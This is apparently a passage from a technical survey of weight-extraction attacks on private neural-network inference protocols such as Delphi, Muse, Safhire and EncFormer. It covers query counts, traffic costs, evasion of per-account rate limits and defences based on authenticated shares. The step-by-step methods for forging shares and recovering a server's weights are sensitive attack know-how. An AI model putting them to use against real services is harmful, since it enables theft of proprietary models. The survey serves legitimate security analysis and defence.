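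These numbers fit the method. At two queries per tie test, 45.8 queries allow about 22 tests, and halving a range 22 times narrows it to about one four-millionth of its original width. Hiding the scores does increase the number of queries the attack needs. ImageNet models usually distinguish 1,000 classes, so the score-based attack would need about a thousandth of a query per parameter, and SEEK needs about 46,000 times as many.

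SEEK's query count is less striking compared with those of other attacks that see only labels. According to the survey by Chen and Fan, an earlier black-box attack needed 20 to 50 queries per parameter to recover a single-layer model. SEEK recovers an 18-layer network at about the same rate. Other black-box attacks train a substitute network on the labels and use less than one query per parameter, but they aim only for fidelity.

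#### Errors and depth

Errors don't build up with depth because the client in SEEK measures the size of a shift that it chose itself, without relying on its estimates of the later weights. It only needs to detect through the later layers that something changed, regardless of how many layers there are or what their weights are. Errors in different layers are therefore independent.

This also means that the client can attack the layers in any order or all at once, because it needs no result from one layer to start on another. An attacker with many accounts could use each one to attack a different part of the network.

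In the experiment, the average error in the weights nevertheless tended to be larger in layers closer to the output (except the last layer, which the client recovers by a different method). Chen and Fan attribute this to rare cases in which a change raises both tied scores by nearly the same amount. Suppose a hidden value has weight 2 in one score and 2.001 in the other, and the client's tie test can detect differences of 0.01. The client then detects no difference until its shift is about 10 past the true boundary. Such cases are more likely near the output, where hidden values affect the scores in a simpler way. Repeating the measurement at a different tie should correct most of the resulting errors.

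### What a test in PyTorch leaves open

Chen and Fan ran their attack on a network in PyTorch, a software library for ordinary neural networks. PyTorch uses floating-point numbers, has no modulus and doesn't add the small random errors that some secure protocols produce. Their result shows that the search procedure works on a large network when the hidden values respond to shifts as they should, but not how many queries the attack would need against a working protocol with fixed-point numbers.

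The algorithm places no upper limit on η, but the modulus of a real protocol would. This limit is unlikely to cause much trouble, because the client can keep the values it reads small. Ghodsi and colleagues, for example, follow Delphi in storing numbers with 15 bits and use a 31-bit modulus, which leaves plenty of room.

Rounding is a more serious concern because it can erase a small change before it reaches the scores. Suppose the protocol keeps only 8 binary digits after the point when it rescales its numbers. A change of less than 1/256 may then disappear, and the client may place the boundary too far away by about that much. With an input of 16, this throws the weight off by only about 1/4,096, so the client can still round to the correct weight if the stored weights also have 8 binary digits after the point.

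Hector and colleagues saw a similar effect in their attack on neural networks in small embedded devices. They simulated laser faults that set single bits of the weights to 1, and compared the device's output with and without each fault. When the device rounded only its weights to 8 bits, they could easily recover most of the bits. When it also rounded the hidden values and the outputs, many faults didn't change the output. They still recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits of a small image classifier's weights, using about 1,500 specially designed inputs. Rounding should hinder a client in private inference less, because the client can choose the size of its shifts, which their attacker can't do with faults.

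If rescaling adds a small random error in every query, two equal scores may come out slightly different each time, so the label near a tie becomes partly random. The client can use a wider margin in its tie test or repeat each query and take the majority label, but either remedy would reduce accuracy or raise the number of queries above 45.8 per parameter.

The faster ReLU by Ghodsi and colleagues would blur the boundary that SEEK measures. Their circuit ignores the lowest k bits when it determines the sign of x. In one version, it replaces a small positive x with 0 with probability (2^k − x)/2^k. If k is 12, an x of 1,024 becomes 0 in three out of four runs. The tie would then break at a different shift in each run, over a range of about 4,000 units. A client that knows this formula could estimate the boundary from how often the tie breaks, but this too would take more queries. Ghodsi and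 colleagues did not design this ReLU as a defence, and its effect on SEEK is untested.

### Shuffling and other activation functions

A server might try to stop the attack by shuffling a layer's hidden values before the secure computation, so that the client doesn't know which one it is shifting. Chen and Fan expect this to make the attack harder only by a constant factor, but they give no calculation or experiment to support this. The factor could depend on the layer's width, because a client that needs about 20 tests for one hidden value would face a new order in every query.

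Chen and Fan expect the method to work in essentially the same way for other functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU6, which also caps its output at 6, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. With a constant of 0.01, the client could recover a negative x by adding η before the function and subtracting 0.01η afterwards. The two shifts would cancel until x + η became positive.

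Swish, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, has no corner at which a tie would suddenly break. Chen and Fan suggest shifting the hidden values to where Swish is nearly linear. They also suggest using the safe-error idea against private decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. A client could change one intermediate value and check whether the final prediction changes. They did not test either extension, and they leave the analysis of decision trees to future work.

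## What the query counts mean

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their cheating client with a black-box attacker, who chooses inputs and reads scores but can't alter the intermediate values. Their ratio of 24 to 312 therefore measures how much the shifts add to the access every client already has. It doesn't measure how long an attack takes or what it costs, which depend on the size of the network and the cost of a run.

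### How a black-box attacker finds the weights

If an attacker moves the input to a ReLU network along a line, the score changes at a constant rate until some ReLU switches on or off, which changes the rate. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes the usual search, in which the attacker picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find where the rate changes. The literature calls these places critical points, but Chen and Fan use that term for ties, which are different, so *switch points* is clearer here.

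The toy network shows what a switch point reveals, if we ignore the modulus. With the second input held at 1, the score is 0 until the first input reaches −3, falls by 2 per unit until it reaches 0.5, and then stays at −7. The bend at 0.5 comes from the first hidden value, which is 2 · 0.5 − 1 = 0 there. Across this bend, the score's rate of change with respect to the first input rises by 2, from −2 to 0, and its rate of change with respect to the second input falls by 1, from −6 to −7. These changes, (2, −1), are the first row of W₁ times the neuron's outgoing weight, which is 1 here. The attacker can't separate the two factors, so it learns the row only up to scale.

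The bend also doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. A neuron with the row (−2, 1) and the same outgoing weight would bend the score in the same place and by the same amount. Resolving these signs was the slow part of the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that this attack generally needs a polynomial number of queries but exponential time. A client that can bypass ReLUs doesn't need to find switch points or resolve signs, and it read the same row in two queries.

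Depth makes the black-box search harder because the attacker can reach a deep neuron only through the earlier layers, whose ReLUs set many values to 0. A weight that multiplies a 0 has no effect on the bend, so each switch point reveals only part of the neuron's row. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how the attacker has to collect and combine several points for the same neuron. The attacker doesn't know in advance which neuron or layer a point belongs to. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier attacks mistook neurons in later layers for neurons in the layer under attack, and in practice failed beyond the third layer. Numerical errors also accumulate from layer to layer.

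If the service returns only labels, the attacker cannot measure the output's rate of change. It must instead follow the boundary between two labels and look for places where the boundary bends. Measuring the boundary's direction on each side of a bend takes a separate search for every input dimension.

### The 2020 baseline

The black-box attack by Carlini and colleagues needed 2^18.5 queries (about 370,000) for a network with 4,020 parameters and 2^21.5 (about 3.0 million) for one with 100,480. That is 92 queries per parameter for the smaller network and 30 for the larger. When the network outputs a single score, the cheating client always needs one query per weight, so the wide range in the published ratio between the two attacks' query counts comes entirely from the black-box attack.

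For the 784-128-1 network, the query formula gives 785 · 128 + 129 = 100,609 runs, including the biases. The black-box attack took 29 times as many on the same network.

This ratio depends on which black-box attack counts as the best. An older attack in the same comparison took only 2^20.2 queries (about 1.2 million) on this network, 12 times as many as the cheating client. But the weights it recovered were off by up to 0.29, compared with about a billionth for Carlini and colleagues' attack. Cheating should therefore give a smaller advantage to someone who needs only a rough copy.

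The ratio of 29 is probably too low in two other respects. With 10 scores instead of one, the cheating client would need only 10,334 runs. Black-box attackers gain less from extra scores. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses all the scores at a switch point, where each one provides another measurement of the same row. This makes the recovered weights more precise without extra queries, but doesn't divide the number of queries by the number of scores. If the black-box count stayed at 3.0 million, the ratio would be nearly 290.

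The two settings also differ in precision. Carlini and colleagues assume that the service computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which lets them measure tiny changes in the score. A Delphi-style service stores numbers with about 15 bits. An attacker who followed the protocol would have much coarser measurements and would probably need more queries, if the attack worked at all.

### Progress since 2020

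Research on black-box extraction has advanced mostly towards deeper networks and services that reveal less. The 2023 paper on polynomial-time extraction removed the exponential search for signs. Its largest test network had 8 hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but as Liu and colleagues point out, the test assumed that the attacker already knew the absolute values of the weights. Liu and colleagues ran the whole attack on networks with 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. Their attack needs many more switch points at the start than the 2020 method does, so it does not lower the baseline.

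*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops another condition of the 2020 attack, that the attacker knows the network's architecture. This matters little in private inference because the client already knows the layer sizes.

#### Extraction from labels

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave a polynomial-time method for services that return only labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) then found that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack, and that finding an input at which such a neuron switches on or off becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper's remedy is to recover the neuron's weights through the next layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reduces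 computing time instead. In one test, its method took 4.22 hours to finish a job that would have taken the 2024 method over a month.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. The networks classify small images and have hidden layers of 16 neurons. With four hidden layers, the attack took 2^32.3 queries, or about 5.3 billion. With six, it took 2^36.6, or about 106 billion. The attack used nearly all of these queries to locate bends in the label boundary, at roughly 265,000 per bend. The deeper networks needed more queries because the attack used 400,000 bends instead of 20,000.

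These counts provide the deep label-only baseline that was missing when Chen and Fan published SEEK. The network with four hidden layers has about 13,500 parameters, so the black-box attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter. SEEK averaged 45.8 queries per parameter on ResNet-18. If that rate carried over, SEEK would need about 620,000 queries for this network, roughly 8,600 times fewer than the black-box attack, and about 160,000 times fewer for the network with six hidden layers. Nobody has run SEEK on these networks, but even if the rate were off by a factor of ten, shifts would still give a much larger advantage here than in the published comparison, where both attackers see a score.

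#### A full transformer block

A recent attack on transformers, the networks behind language models, appears to need fewer queries per parameter than the cheating client does. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered blocks with up to 1,049,088 parameters using 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. The method also worked when the target computed with 16-bit numbers, although the copy's outputs were then off by up to about 0.8%.

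However, each of these queries returns a vector of 256 numbers, while the networks in the Muse comparison return one. The transformer attack uses 67 to 120 returned numbers per parameter, and the cheating client uses one. That 67- to 120-fold difference falls inside the published range of 24 to 312. The settings also differ because Zheng and colleagues attack one synthetic block whose input vectors they choose and whose output they see directly, so they don't have to work backward through later layers.

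*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) is another example of how much the count depends on what a query returns. Its attack needed only 5,712 queries for a network with 270,000 parameters, because the protocol it targeted shows the client every layer's output in shuffled order. The attack recovered each layer's weights only up to reordering. For black-box attacks on ordinary ReLU networks, the paper still cites the 2020 figures of 2^18.5 to 2^21.5 queries. The published ratio therefore still holds for the four small networks it is based on, but it is a poor guide to deep networks or to services that return only labels.

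### Time, traffic and money

SEEK needed 45.8 queries per parameter on ResNet-18, close to the 30 per parameter that the black-box attack needed on the 784-128-1 network. SEEK's total is 180 times as high because ResNet-18 is much larger.

The table converts some of these counts into time and traffic. The times are based on one second per run and no parallel work. The traffic figures include only the garbled circuits, at the 17.2 kilobytes per ReLU that Ghodsi and colleagues give for Delphi. ResNet-18 applies about 2.3 million ReLUs to a standard ImageNet photograph, so each run requires about 40 gigabytes of traffic.

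| Network | Attack | Runs | Time | Garbled circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-10 | Shifts, 10 scores | 10,334 | 2.9 hours | 23 GB |
| 784-128-1 | Shifts, one score | 100,609 | 28 hours | 220 GB |
| 784-128-1 | Black-box, one score | 3.0 million | 34 days | 6.5 TB |
| ResNet-18 | Shifts, 1,000 scores | about 11,700 | 3.3 hours | 460 TB |
| ResNet-18 | SEEK, label only | 536 million | 17 years | 21 million TB |

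One second per query is plausible for the small networks but far too low for ResNet-18. A one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than five minutes to transfer the 40 gigabytes each query needs. At that rate, the score-based attack would take about six weeks and SEEK about 5,400 years. Even on the smaller ResNet-32, Delphi takes about 13 seconds per query, not counting preprocessing. Ordinary users hardly notice preprocessing because it can run overnight, but an attacker who sends queries continuously has to wait for it every time.

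More efficient protocols also reduce the resources an attack needs. Ghodsi and colleagues' faster ReLU needs up to 4.7 times less storage for its circuits, which would reduce the traffic for SEEK to about 4.5 million terabytes.

If we roughly assume that data transfer costs 5 cents per gigabyte, sending the circuits for the 784-128-1 network costs about $11 with shifts and $330 with the black-box attack. For ResNet-18, sending them costs $2 per run, or about $23,000 for the score-based attack and over $1 billion for SEEK. The attacker would pay these costs if the service charged clients for traffic.

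A thief would compare such sums with the cost of training a similar network, which Carlini and colleagues say includes collecting the data, training many trial versions to find good settings, and the final training run. A ResNet-18 trained on public photographs would not be worth a billion dollars to copy. The attacks make more sense against a small network trained on data that the thief can't get, such as medical records, especially if the service reveals its scores.

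### Rate limits and many accounts

Suppose the server allows each account 1,000 runs a day. A client that sees the scores would then need 11 days to recover the 784-128-10 network and 12 days to recover ResNet-18. SEEK, which works without the scores, would need nearly 1,500 years for ResNet-18. A rate limit is therefore weak protection for a service that returns scores, but combined with hidden scores it can make a large network impractical to recover from a single account.

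An attacker can open more accounts, though, and so bypass defences that assume a single client. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, 2026) addresses such defences. The score-based attack is nearly as easy to divide among accounts as SEEK. The client can send the queries in any order because it doesn't need to know any weights to choose its shifts. Only the solving has to start from the last layer. The client has to repeat only those queries whose equations turn out to have no unique solution.

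More accounts reduce the waiting time but not the total work. With 1,000 accounts at 1,000 runs a day each, SEEK would finish ResNet-18 in about a year and a half, but the server would have to send about 40,000 terabytes of circuits every day, which its owner would notice. For the 784-128-10 network, 11 new accounts that each stay within the limit for one day are enough, and the owner might well overlook them.

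The number of queries is almost the only sign of an attack that the owner can see. An ordinary prediction service can look for strange inputs, such as images with a single bright pixel, but in private inference the masks hide the inputs.

#### Stealing only some layers

A cheating client may need to steal only the last layers of a network, because companies often start from a public network and retrain only those layers on their own data. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 inputs and outputs 1,000 scores. A client that sees the scores can recover all 513,000 of the layer's weights and biases in 513 runs, within a single day's allowance of 1,000.

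A cheating client who wants only an earlier layer would need SEEK. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 9,408 weights, and recovering them would take about 430,000 queries at the average number of queries per weight. That would take five days if each query took one second. On a gigabit connection, the same queries would take more than four years, but a few hundred accounts with separate connections could finish in about a week if the server could keep up.

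## Which other private inference protocols expose their weights

The shift attack applies beyond Delphi to any protocol in which the client holds additive shares between layers and the server accepts whatever shares the client uses next. Many of the faster protocols work this way, including several from 2026. Other protocols show the client the hidden values in shuffled order, and the client can learn about the weights from these values, sometimes while following the protocol.

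### Four conditions

A client can use shifts to recover weights if a protocol meets four conditions:

1. The client takes part in the computation between layers, not only at the start and the end.
2. At these points, the client holds an additive share of each hidden value.
3. The server doesn't check that the client uses the share it is supposed to hold.
4. The client sees an output that depends on the shifted values.

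Srinivasan and colleagues name six semi-honest protocols that use additive shares, interact with the client at every layer and reveal the result to the client: MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi, CrypTFlow2, SecureML and EzPC. Few protocols protect the client's shares, but Muse, CRISP and SIMC (by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues) do.

The output condition is easy to meet because SEEK needs only a label, though scores make the attack much faster. The condition fails only if someone else receives the output and keeps it from the client.

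### Protocols for ReLU networks

Like a Delphi client, a MiniONN client enters its share of each linear layer's output into a joint ReLU computation, and it can add a shift to that share first.

CrypTFlow2 (2020) and Cheetah (2022) pass values between layers much as Gazelle does. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in protocols of this kind, the client sends its encrypted share and the server adds its own before applying the weights. Nothing forces the client to encrypt the share it got from the previous ReLU. The client can also alter its share of the layer's output before the next ReLU.

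OptiPrime is a faster successor to Cheetah. It packs more useful numbers into each ciphertext that the server returns, so the two parties exchange fewer ciphertexts. Like Cheetah and CrypTFlow2, it assumes that both parties follow the protocol. Yu and colleagues argue that OptiPrime keeps the privacy guarantees of the protocols it builds on because their changes add no messages or rounds. By the same reasoning, it also keeps those protocols' exposure to altered shares. Si Chen and Junfeng Fan co-wrote both OptiPrime and SEEK.

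OptiPrime's extra speed also helps an attacker. One ResNet-18 inference takes 2.9 seconds, so if the service returned all 1,000 scores, the score-based attack would take a little over nine hours, instead of about six weeks with Delphi on a gigabit connection. SEEK would still take about 49 years.

### Protocols for transformers

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a semi-honest protocol for transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. It uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and shares for the non-linear steps. To turn shares back into a ciphertext, the client encrypts its share and the server adds its own without checking what the client encrypted. This happens four times per layer, so with BERT-base's 12 layers, a client has 48 chances in each run to shift a whole set of hidden values.

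A client that can shift hidden values can't necessarily recover the weights, because the published attacks rely on the shape of the ReLU and EncFormer uses other functions.

EncFormer's feed-forward layers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. EncFormer replaces GELU with 0 for very negative inputs, with the input itself for very positive ones, and with polynomials in between. A large shift can therefore force the output to 0 or let the input through unchanged, just as it can with a ReLU. The client has plenty of room for such shifts, because EncFormer's shares are numbers modulo 2^43 with 13 fractional bits, so a quarter of the modulus is about 268 million in ordinary units.

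Layer normalization usually divides a set of values by a measure of their spread. EncFormer only subtracts the mean and multiplies by fixed constants. Both operations are linear, so the client has no nonlinear step to bypass here.

The main obstacle to the attack is softmax, which transformers use in *attention*, the step that determines how much each word in a text influences the others. EncFormer replaces softmax with (x + c)⁵ divided by a constant. This function has no flat or straight section, so the client can't use a large shift to make its output constant or linear. Just before this step, the server multiplies two encrypted matrices, and the client gets no share of either. At best, the client could learn the product of the two weight matrices used to compute them. Neither published shift attack covers this case.

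#### Choosing an expert

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, give the client something else to alter. Their semi-honest protocol runs mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only one of them for each word. The server must not find out which expert the layer uses, because this would reveal something about the client's text. The two parties therefore hold shares of a selection vector, which has a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. The client encrypts its share of this vector, the server adds its own, and the server uses the encrypted sum to combine the experts' weight matrices:

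t₁W₁ + t₂W₂ + t₃W₃.

Suppose the selection vector is (0, 1, 0), so the layer should use the second expert. If the client adds 1 to its share of the first entry, the layer uses W₁ + W₂. If it also subtracts 1 from its share of the second entry, the layer uses W₁ alone. The client doesn't know which expert the protocol selected, but it can submit the same text repeatedly and try each possibility. It could reach experts that its text would never activate, or switch off all the experts in a layer.

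The client also encrypts its shares of the layer's ordinary hidden values without a check, as in EncFormer. SecMoE also uses a selection vector to pick the right polynomial piece in its approximation of GELU. If the client contributes a share of that vector, it could select a straight piece without a large shift. These points follow from the protocol's design, and a complete attack would still have to deal with softmax.

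### Structure and experiment

All of these conclusions about particular protocols are based on published designs. No published experiment seems to have used shifts against a working implementation of any of them.

The designs are good evidence that a client can shift hidden values, since an implementation could prevent this only with a check that its published description leaves out. They are weaker evidence about how many queries it takes to recover the weights, because that number depends on rounding, the size of the modulus and, above all, the non-linear functions.

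| Protocol | Non-linear steps | What the client can alter | Evidence that it can recover weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniONN, Gazelle, CrypTFlow2, Cheetah, OptiPrime | ReLU | Its shares before and after each ReLU | Published attacks fit the design, but the experiments used ordinary networks |
| EncFormer | Approximations of GELU, softmax and layer normalization | Its shares at four points per layer | No complete attack published |
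| SecMoE | Approximations of GELU and softmax | Its shares of hidden values and of the expert selection | No complete attack published |

### Protocols without intermediate shares

A protocol can avoid the shift attack by never giving the client a share of a hidden value. According to Chen and Fan, it can do this by using garbled circuits for the whole network or by using fully homomorphic encryption.

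If the server garbles the whole network as a single circuit, every hidden value exists only as labels inside that circuit. The client can choose a different input, which the protocol allows, but it cannot add to a value in the middle of the network.

This protection requires that the oblivious transfer be secure against a cheating receiver and that the server do the garbling. A client that garbled the circuit could make it output the server's weights instead of a prediction, and in a basic protocol the server would not notice. The main drawback is the amount of communication, because the circuit must also perform all the multiplications that Delphi does with homomorphic encryption.

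With fully homomorphic encryption, the client sends its encrypted input, the server computes every layer on ciphertexts, and the client decrypts only the result. Without a way to reduce the noise in ciphertexts, this works only for shallow networks, up to about 3 or 4 layers according to Chen and Fan. Deeper networks need *bootstrapping*, a slow operation that reduces the noise in a ciphertext without decrypting it. Avoiding interaction may now slow inference only modestly for some models. On BERT-base, Zhu and colleagues measured EncFormer, which is interactive, as 1.9 and 3.5 times faster than two systems that use only homomorphic encryption.

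Xue and colleagues also consider non-interactive encrypted inference safer against attacks that work layer by layer. This kind of inference does not stop attacks that only choose inputs and read scores, such as their own attack or black-box extraction, and the server must still guard against malformed ciphertexts.

### Protocols that show shuffled hidden values

Some protocols save time by letting the client compute the non-linear steps alone. Li and colleagues cite measurements in which these steps take 75% to 90% of the total time when both parties compute them securely. If the client sees the hidden values, it can apply the ReLU or GELU in ordinary arithmetic and return the results, which makes inference tens of times faster.

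Without further protection, the client would see the inputs and outputs of every linear layer and could solve for the weights. Earlier designs tried to prevent this by limiting the number of queries or by making the weights random, but neither was enough. More recent protocols shuffle the values before the client sees them. The client can still compute the ReLU, which treats each value separately, and the server can restore the original order afterwards. A hundred values have more than 10^157 possible orders, too many to guess, but two attacks from 2026 succeed without guessing.

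#### Sorted columns from Safhire

Safhire (2025) also exposes the server's weights. The server computes a linear layer on encrypted values, shuffles the outputs and sends them to the client. The client decrypts them, applies the ReLU, encrypts the results and sends them back. The server keeps the order secret from the client except in the last layer, where it leaves the scores unshuffled.

Safhire relies on the combination of shuffling and encryption noise to protect the weights. Kim and Lee show that the client can remove the noise by rounding. The layer's outputs are multiples of a known step, such as 1/256 for 8-bit numbers. Decryption gives the right answer only if the noise is smaller than half a step, so whenever the protocol works correctly, a curious client can get the exact output by rounding to the nearest multiple of the step.

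The client then needs d + 1 queries for a layer with d inputs. It first sends a vector of zeros and receives the biases in shuffled order. It then sends each of the d unit vectors, and each reply contains one column of the weight matrix plus the biases, also shuffled. The client sorts the values in each reply by size because their original order carries no reliable information.

The first layer of the toy network has rows (2, −1) and (1, 3) and no biases. Suppose the step is 1 and the noise is less than 0.5. For the input (1, 0), the client might see 1.2 and 1.9, which it rounds to 1 and 2. For (0, 1), it might see 3.3 and −1.1, which it rounds and sorts to −1 and 3. The client now knows which weights are in each column, but not which ones share a row. The rows could be (2, −1) and (1, 3), or (2, 3) and (1, −1), which give different networks.

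Kim and Lee recover sorted columns of weights plus biases, not the weight matrix. In the first layer of ResNet-20, which has 27 inputs and 16 outputs, each column has about 21 trillion possible orders if its entries are all different. If the layer has biases, the client also can't separate them from the weights, because after sorting it no longer knows which bias goes with which weight.

A client might be able to resolve this ambiguity with more queries. In the toy network, the input (1, 1) would return 1 and 4 for the correct matrix but 0 and 5 for the alternative. Safhire also keeps the same order throughout a session. If a client can make several queries in one session, it should be able to match entries across replies and recover the matrix up to the order of its rows. The paper does not pursue either idea.

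#### The Safhire experiment

Kim and Lee tested the attack on a ResNet-20 with 21 convolutional layers, using the same encryption library as Safhire. They recovered the sorted columns of every layer with zero error. The attack took 5,712 queries, the sum of d + 1 over all layers. They got the same result when the server picked a new order for every query. This test is stronger evidence than the simulations of the shift attacks because the attack worked on replies that went through real encryption.

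Only the 28 queries to the first layer are ordinary inputs. To query a later layer, the client must send a unit vector where an honest client would send the output of its ReLU. This is allowed under Safhire's threat model, which assumes the client may send arbitrary values and try to reverse-engineer the model. The server restores the order before it multiplies, so the client doesn't know which column it is reading. If the order stays the same, the client still reads every column once after making one query per column. If the order of the inputs changes with every query, the client sometimes reads a column it already has and needs more queries. The widest layer, with 576 inputs, would then take about 5,400 queries.

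The client can identify the network from the sorted columns but can't run it from them. The columns distinguished all 190 pairs among 20 networks with the same architecture and matched 15 fine-tuned networks to their originals. They also raised the accuracy of a copy trained on the network's scores by up to 3.1 percentage points.

Safhire suggests adding more noise as a defense. With noise 100 times the half-step, the attack still identified all 20 networks, and the network's accuracy was unchanged at 82.2%. With noise 1,000 times the half-step, the identification failed, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. The client can also average repeated replies, and five repetitions at this noise level reduced its mean error from 0.92 to 0.38.

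Safhire also appeals to *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about a change in the data. Its guarantee compares two inputs to the same network, but protecting the weights requires comparing two networks on the same input. The argument fails even for inputs, because noise smaller than half a step never makes two different outputs look alike.

#### Aligning the values in a transformer

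Li and colleagues recover complete weight matrices from transformers, though the rows and columns may be in a different order. As with the swapped toy network, the reordering doesn't change what the network computes.

The client first has to put the values from different queries into a common order. If two runs produce nearly the same hidden values, it can match each value in one run to the closest value in the other. For example, if one run produces 15.01, 2.00 and 7.02, and another produces 7.01, 15.00 and 2.01, the client can pair the values without knowing which positions in the network they come from. For vectors with thousands of entries, a standard algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total difference.

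The client can't change a text by a tiny amount, as it can an image, because changing a word shifts the hidden values too much. The attack instead uses the random error of one unit in the last digit that common methods for rescaling numbers add. With 18 binary digits after the point, one unit is about 4 millionths. The client submits the same prompt repeatedly, and the error makes the hidden values slightly different each time. At this precision, the matching misplaced at most 4 values per vector, in vectors of 512 to 3,072 values.

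After aligning the vectors, the client writes one equation for each run. If the rows of X are the aligned inputs of a linear layer and the rows of Y are its aligned outputs, then Y = XW, and the client can solve for W if X has enough independent rows. The small random errors provide these rows, since without them every run would give the same equation. But the rows are so similar that small numerical errors can greatly change the solution, so the client collects 16 times as many runs as the widest layer has inputs and discards the least reliable directions. This takes 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,152 for GPT-2.

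The estimated cost is less than one dollar per model, based on a commercial language-model service's price per token and prompts that produce very short answers. A service running a secure protocol would probably charge more.

The recovered weights are close to the originals, but the copied model needs further training to perform about as well. The copy of GPT-2 had a *perplexity* of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original; lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy reached 21.15. Both models are small, and Li and colleagues expect accuracy to decline for larger ones.

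Researchers disagree about which protocols are open to these attacks. Li and colleagues include Centaur among the systems that reveal shuffled values, but Kim and Lee say it keeps intermediate values encrypted or secret-shared and reveals only the final output.

### Choosing, forging and reading

These attacks differ in what the client does. It can choose its input, which every protocol allows. It can forge a hidden value, for example by altering its share. Or it can read a hidden value that the protocol reveals.

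| Attack | Chooses inputs | Forges hidden values | Reads hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box extraction | Yes | No | No |
| Muse attack and SEEK | Yes | Yes, through its shares | No |
| Kim and Lee, first layer | Yes | No | Yes, shuffled |
| Kim and Lee, later layers | Not needed | Yes, by replacing whole values | Yes, shuffled |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, one ordinary prompt | No | Yes, shuffled |

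In the attack on transformers, the client is strictly semi-honest. It sends a valid prompt, returns correct results for every non-linear step and afterwards analyses what it has seen. Checking its shares would therefore not detect the attack. A semi-honest security proof would not rule out the attack either, because the proof would have to give the simulator the shuffled values as part of what the client may see.

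Hiding the intermediate values from a client does not stop it from forging them. Li and colleagues propose that the two parties compute layer normalization securely, so that the client never sees both the input and the output of the same linear layer. If the parties use unchecked additive shares for this, a cheating client can still shift those shares. Kim and Lee list Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 among the designs that avoid their attack, but clients of these three protocols can still forge the hidden values they can't read.

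## How authenticated shares stop the attack

A server can stop a client from altering its shares by attaching a secret check value to every hidden value. A client that shifts a hidden value must also shift its check value by the right amount, which it can only guess. Muse, SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP, which aim for client-malicious security, all use this method.

### The check

The server picks a random key α from 0 to p − 1 and keeps it secret. For each hidden value x, the two parties hold additive shares of x and of αx, the *tag* of x. A share of x together with a share of its tag is an *authenticated share*.

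Suppose that the client adds δ to its share of x and ε to its share of the tag. The new tag fits the new value only if

αx + ε = α(x + δ), which means ε = αδ.

The client chooses δ and ε but doesn't know α. Its share of the tag reveals nothing about α, because the server's share masks the tag. Since p is prime and δ is not zero, exactly one key, α = ε/δ, satisfies the equation, so the client succeeds with probability 1/p. Xu and colleagues use a 44-bit prime, which makes the chance less than one in 8 trillion.

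In the toy network, the first hidden value is 2, and its shares are 96 for the client and 7 for the server. If the key α is 30, the tag is 60, which the parties might split into 12 for the client and 48 for the server. If the client enters 99 instead of 96, the hidden value becomes 5 and its correct tag becomes 150, or 49 modulo 101, but the tag shares still add up to 60. To pass the check, the client would have to add 3 · 30 = 90 to its share of the tag. Each of the 101 possible keys gives a different value for 3α, so the client has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right one.

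The client must not find out how far off the tag is. Here the difference is 49 − 60 = −11, or 90 modulo 101, and a client that saw this number could divide it by its shift, 3, to get the key. So the client sends its share of the difference to the server, which adds its own share and stops the run if the total isn't zero.

One key covers every value in a run, so a client that guessed it could make any number of shifts. But in Xu and colleagues' protocol, the server picks a new key for each run, so a correct guess works for only one query. A wrong guess exposes the client. An honest client almost never fails the check, so the owner can block an account after a single failure, whereas a Delphi server cannot detect a shift.

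Most of the overhead comes from computing α times the client's share, because the server must not see the share and the client must not see α. The four protocols differ mainly in how they compute this product.

### Muse: no labels without a valid tag

Muse keeps Delphi's online phase almost unchanged and replaces two steps of preprocessing. Srinivasan and colleagues explain the changes one at a time.

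Authentication begins in the linear layers. In Delphi, the client encrypts a mask r and gets back c = Wr − s, its share of the layer's output. In Muse, this step also produces tags that tie the client to the r it used and the c it received. The tags don't prevent cheating on their own, because Delphi's oblivious transfer can't check them.

Muse therefore replaces oblivious transfer with *conditional disclosure of secrets*, which releases a secret only if the other party's hidden input meets a condition. Here the secrets are the circuit labels, and the condition is that the client's numbers match their tags. Suppose the client of the toy network wants to silence the first hidden value, so it asks for the labels for 56 instead of 96. To pass the check, it would have to change its tag share by −40 · 30, which is 12 modulo 101. Unless it guesses 12, it doesn't get valid labels and can't evaluate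 the circuit.

| What a Delphi client can do | Effect | What prevents it in Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Request labels for c + δ | Shift before the ReLU | Conditional disclosure checks the tag of c |
| Encrypt the mask r′ but request labels for r′ − δ′ | Shift after the ReLU | Conditional disclosure checks the tag of r′ |
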